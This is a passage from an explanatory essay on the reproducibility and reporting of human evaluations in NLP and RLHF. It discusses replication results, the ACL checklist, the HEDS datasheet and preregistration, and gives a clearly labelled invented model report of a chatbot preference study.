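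The experiment on definitions failed more seriously. The two original raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions, while the new pair found them in 57%, 51% and 54%. When Belz and colleagues gave the task to language models, their results put the systems in the same order as the original raters' had. This makes the original ranking somewhat more credible, but people and language models can miss the same factual errors.

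When the comparison of two summaries was repeated twice, one repeat confirmed the winner and the other reversed it. The published average ranks correspond to win rates of 59.5% in the original and 53% and 48.5% in the repeats, counting ties as half a win. If each figure comes from about 65 judgements, its margin of error is about 12 points, so all three could reflect the same small preference or none at all.

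The average ranks also suggest that ties were more common in one repeat. If raters always ranked one summary first and the other second, the two averages would add up to 3. They add up to 2.95 in the original study and in one repeat, but to 2.60 in the other repeat, where raters seem to have ranked both summaries first about 40% of the time, compared with 5% elsewhere. The instructions allowed ties only for identical summaries, so the laboratories may have handled ties differently.

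Belz and colleagues list 26 sets of results from 2023 to 2025. The variation was below 10 in eight of them, between 10 and 30 in 13, and above 30 in five. Studies with more raters were generally easier to reproduce. In 13 of the 14 sets with at least seven raters, the variation was below 23. Comparisons between outputs also varied less on average than direct ratings (16.4 against 23.1). The two sets with the most variation came from tasks in which raters had to count something.

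These patterns do not prove that more raters or a different format would fix a given study, because the experiments differed in many ways at once and several of the 26 sets come from the same papers. In one paper, three raters were enough to keep the variation below 10 on all three qualities.

The original authors also supplied detailed information for the repeats, so the results may be better than a laboratory could achieve working only from an ordinary paper. None of the six experiments in the 2025 table tested a chatbot. Repeating an RLHF study would add difficulties if its raters held live conversations or the developer had withdrawn the model.

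### Checklists, datasheets and preregistration

The ACL's Responsible NLP Checklist is the most widely required of the three main tools for better reporting. The ACL introduced it in 2022, and NAACL 2022's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* describes it as based largely on a 2021 checklist from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Authors complete it when they submit a paper. If they used human raters, they must indicate whether the paper includes the full instructions and covers recruitment, payment, consent, ethics approval and the raters' characteristics.

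Under the *Responsible NLP Research Checklist* (2024), authors can answer "no" to a question if they justify it, and that answer is not grounds for rejection. ACL's summary of the checklist mentions the variability of results in the section on computational experiments. A paper could therefore satisfy the section on human raters without reporting a confidence interval, an agreement figure or a reason for its sample size.

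Answers to the Responsible NLP Checklist have recently become public. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), EMNLP 2025 and later conferences in the series publish them with each accepted paper. Incorrect or misleading answers can lead to rejection without a full review.

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is much more detailed. Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, present the current version as an online form in five parts, covering the resources, the systems, the sample and raters, the qualities judged, and ethics. Among other things, researchers have to record:

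- how many outputs they evaluated per system, how they selected them, and the method and result of a power analysis
- how many raters they used, whether the raters were experts, and whether the researchers knew them or took part themselves
- the exact question and definition that raters saw, and every answer they could give
- how they excluded raters or judgements, combined the answers and tested for significance
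- how far raters agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers

The form suits many kinds of generated text, so it omits some details that matter for RLHF. It has no questions about the number of training runs, whether the raters also supplied training labels, or how many judgements each rater made. Readers need the last of these to calculate the design effect.

Belz and Thomson recommend completing HEDS before an experiment, as part of a preregistration. To preregister a study, researchers record their hypothesis, design and planned analysis before they collect data, usually on a public site that dates the record. They can later update facts such as the final number of raters, but should not change the design. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) adapts preregistration to NLP and takes its questions about human evaluation, including one about statistical power, from an early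 version of HEDS.

Preregistration shows whether researchers chose their methods before seeing the results, which even a complete report may not reveal. Smith and colleagues, for example, disclosed that they chose their scoring method after seeing the results. Without that disclosure, readers would have had no way of knowing, but a preregistered plan would have shown which method they originally intended to use. Researchers who preregister can still explore the data in other ways, as long as they label those results as exploratory. Preregistration does not fix a poor plan or increase the statistical power of a study of 50 judgements.

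### A model report

None of this requires many pages. The following paragraph reports an invented study of an RLHF chatbot.

> This study tests whether people prefer a small chatbot after RLHF (B) to the same chatbot before RLHF (A). Ten training runs with the same preference labels but different random seeds produced ten pairs of A and B. The raters were 400 adults from a paid online panel in the UK and the US, 40 for each pair, and none had supplied training labels. Each rater held four conversations of at least five turns, in which every message went to both chatbots at once. The chatbots appeared without names and in random order. Each of the 1,600 conversations began with a different request, drawn at random from those users sent to a public chat service in May 2026. None of these requests appeared in the training data. Raters then answered the question "Which chatbot would you rather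 use again for a request like this?" and could choose "no preference". B won 768 conversations, A won 544 and 288 were ties. With ties counted as half a win, B's win rate was 57.0% (95% confidence interval 54.0–60.0%). This interval comes from the win rates of the ten pairs, which ranged from 50% to 63%. The preregistered plan set 55% as the smallest win rate worth detecting. The sample gave about 80% power to detect it, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same rater and a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs. As the plan required, new raters replaced 12 who had sent fewer than five messages in a conversation. Including those 12 would change the win rate to 56.8%. Other raters read 200 of the conversations and made the same choice as the original rater in 116 (58%, kappa 0.32). The full instructions, the conversations without personal details, each judgement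 with an anonymous rater number, and the analysis code are available online.

Each item helps readers avoid a particular mistake.

| Item in the report | Wrong inference that it prevents |
|---|---|
| Prompts | B would also win on very different requests, such as those from hospital staff. |
| Raters | People in every country prefer B, or B won because these raters had trained it. |
| Question wording | B is more accurate. The question was only about which chatbot people would use again. |
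| Ties | Raters chose B in 57% of conversations. They chose it in 48% and had no preference in 18%. |
| Counts at every level | The 1,600 judgements came from 1,600 people and are all independent. |
| Planned smallest difference | A significant result means that B's lead is large enough to matter. The interval includes 54%, which is below the planned 55%. |
| Confidence interval | B's true win rate is exactly 57%. |
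| Agreement | Most people would make the same choice after reading the same conversation. |
| Exclusions | B won only because the researchers removed raters who preferred A. |
| Training runs | RLHF helped in general, when in fact one lucky run produced the whole lead. |
| Data release | The result would be the same however researchers counted ties or grouped the raters. Readers can now check. |

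The interval treats each pair of chatbots as one result, so it allows for differences among raters and among training runs. Treating all 1,600 judgements as independent would have given a narrower interval, from 54.8% to 59.2%. The ten pairs share the same preference labels, so the study cannot show whether RLHF would work equally well with other people's labels.

Published data also let other researchers ask questions that the original team did not consider. Gehrmann and colleagues recommend releasing data so that others can reanalyse it with better methods. They also distinguish between choosing the best model and finding out how good it is. The invented study does only the first. B could still win 57% of the time if both chatbots often gave dangerous advice. Anyone with the conversations could check for it.

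Even careful researchers can make mistakes in a summary. Mei and colleagues offer a paragraph about their own audit as a model for reporting. For yes-or-no questions, the paragraph gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54, while the main text gives 81% and 0.51. The paragraph also says the 284 papers came from 2023 to 2025, but the researchers sampled only 2024 and 2025. They published their annotations, so readers can check which figures are right.

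### Whether checklists improve studies

Critics can reasonably object that forms such as HEDS create work without improving studies. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (2022) acknowledges that completing the form takes substantial effort. Belz and Thomson say that the effort falls considerably with each use and believe that the benefits far outweigh it, but this is their judgement from experience, not an experimental result.

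The best available evidence on the ACL checklist gives the objection some support. Kunilovskaya and colleagues fitted a trend to reporting scores from before 2022 and compared it with later scores. Scores rose slightly when the checklist was introduced, but the researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. Scores then rose more slowly than the earlier trend predicted.

A change in the mix of papers can explain at most part of the slowdown. Studies that evaluate models became much more common after 2022, and they report less than studies that create datasets. But the scores of both kinds of study levelled off at about the same time.

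This is weak evidence that the checklist failed. The earlier trend is based on only four years, and nobody knows how reporting would have changed without the checklist. Some authors may have started reporting more in 2021 because of the NeurIPS checklist, which would make the later change look smaller. The score also includes details that the ACL checklist does not specifically request, such as how researchers trained the raters, so an improvement in the requested details could be hard to see in the average.

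How conferences use a checklist may also matter. Mei and colleagues point out that authors complete it themselves and that reviewers rarely check whether the answers are accurate or complete. Publishing the answers makes them easier to check, but this began only with EMNLP 2025, near the end of the period the audits cover, so its effect is still unknown.

Better reporting also does not guarantee better research. A paper can state clearly that two of its authors rated 30 replies, and the study will still be too small. A form such as HEDS is more likely to improve a study if researchers complete it before collecting data, when they can still change the sample size in response to a question about statistical power. To test this, a conference could randomly assign research teams to complete HEDS before or after their experiments and compare the study designs.

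How much documentation is worthwhile depends on how people will use the result. Mei and colleagues accept that a team testing successive versions of a model may reasonably put speed first. A developer who reads 30 conversations to find obvious faults doesn't need a datasheet. But if the developer publishes a claim that people prefer the new chatbot, readers need at least the information in the model paragraph.
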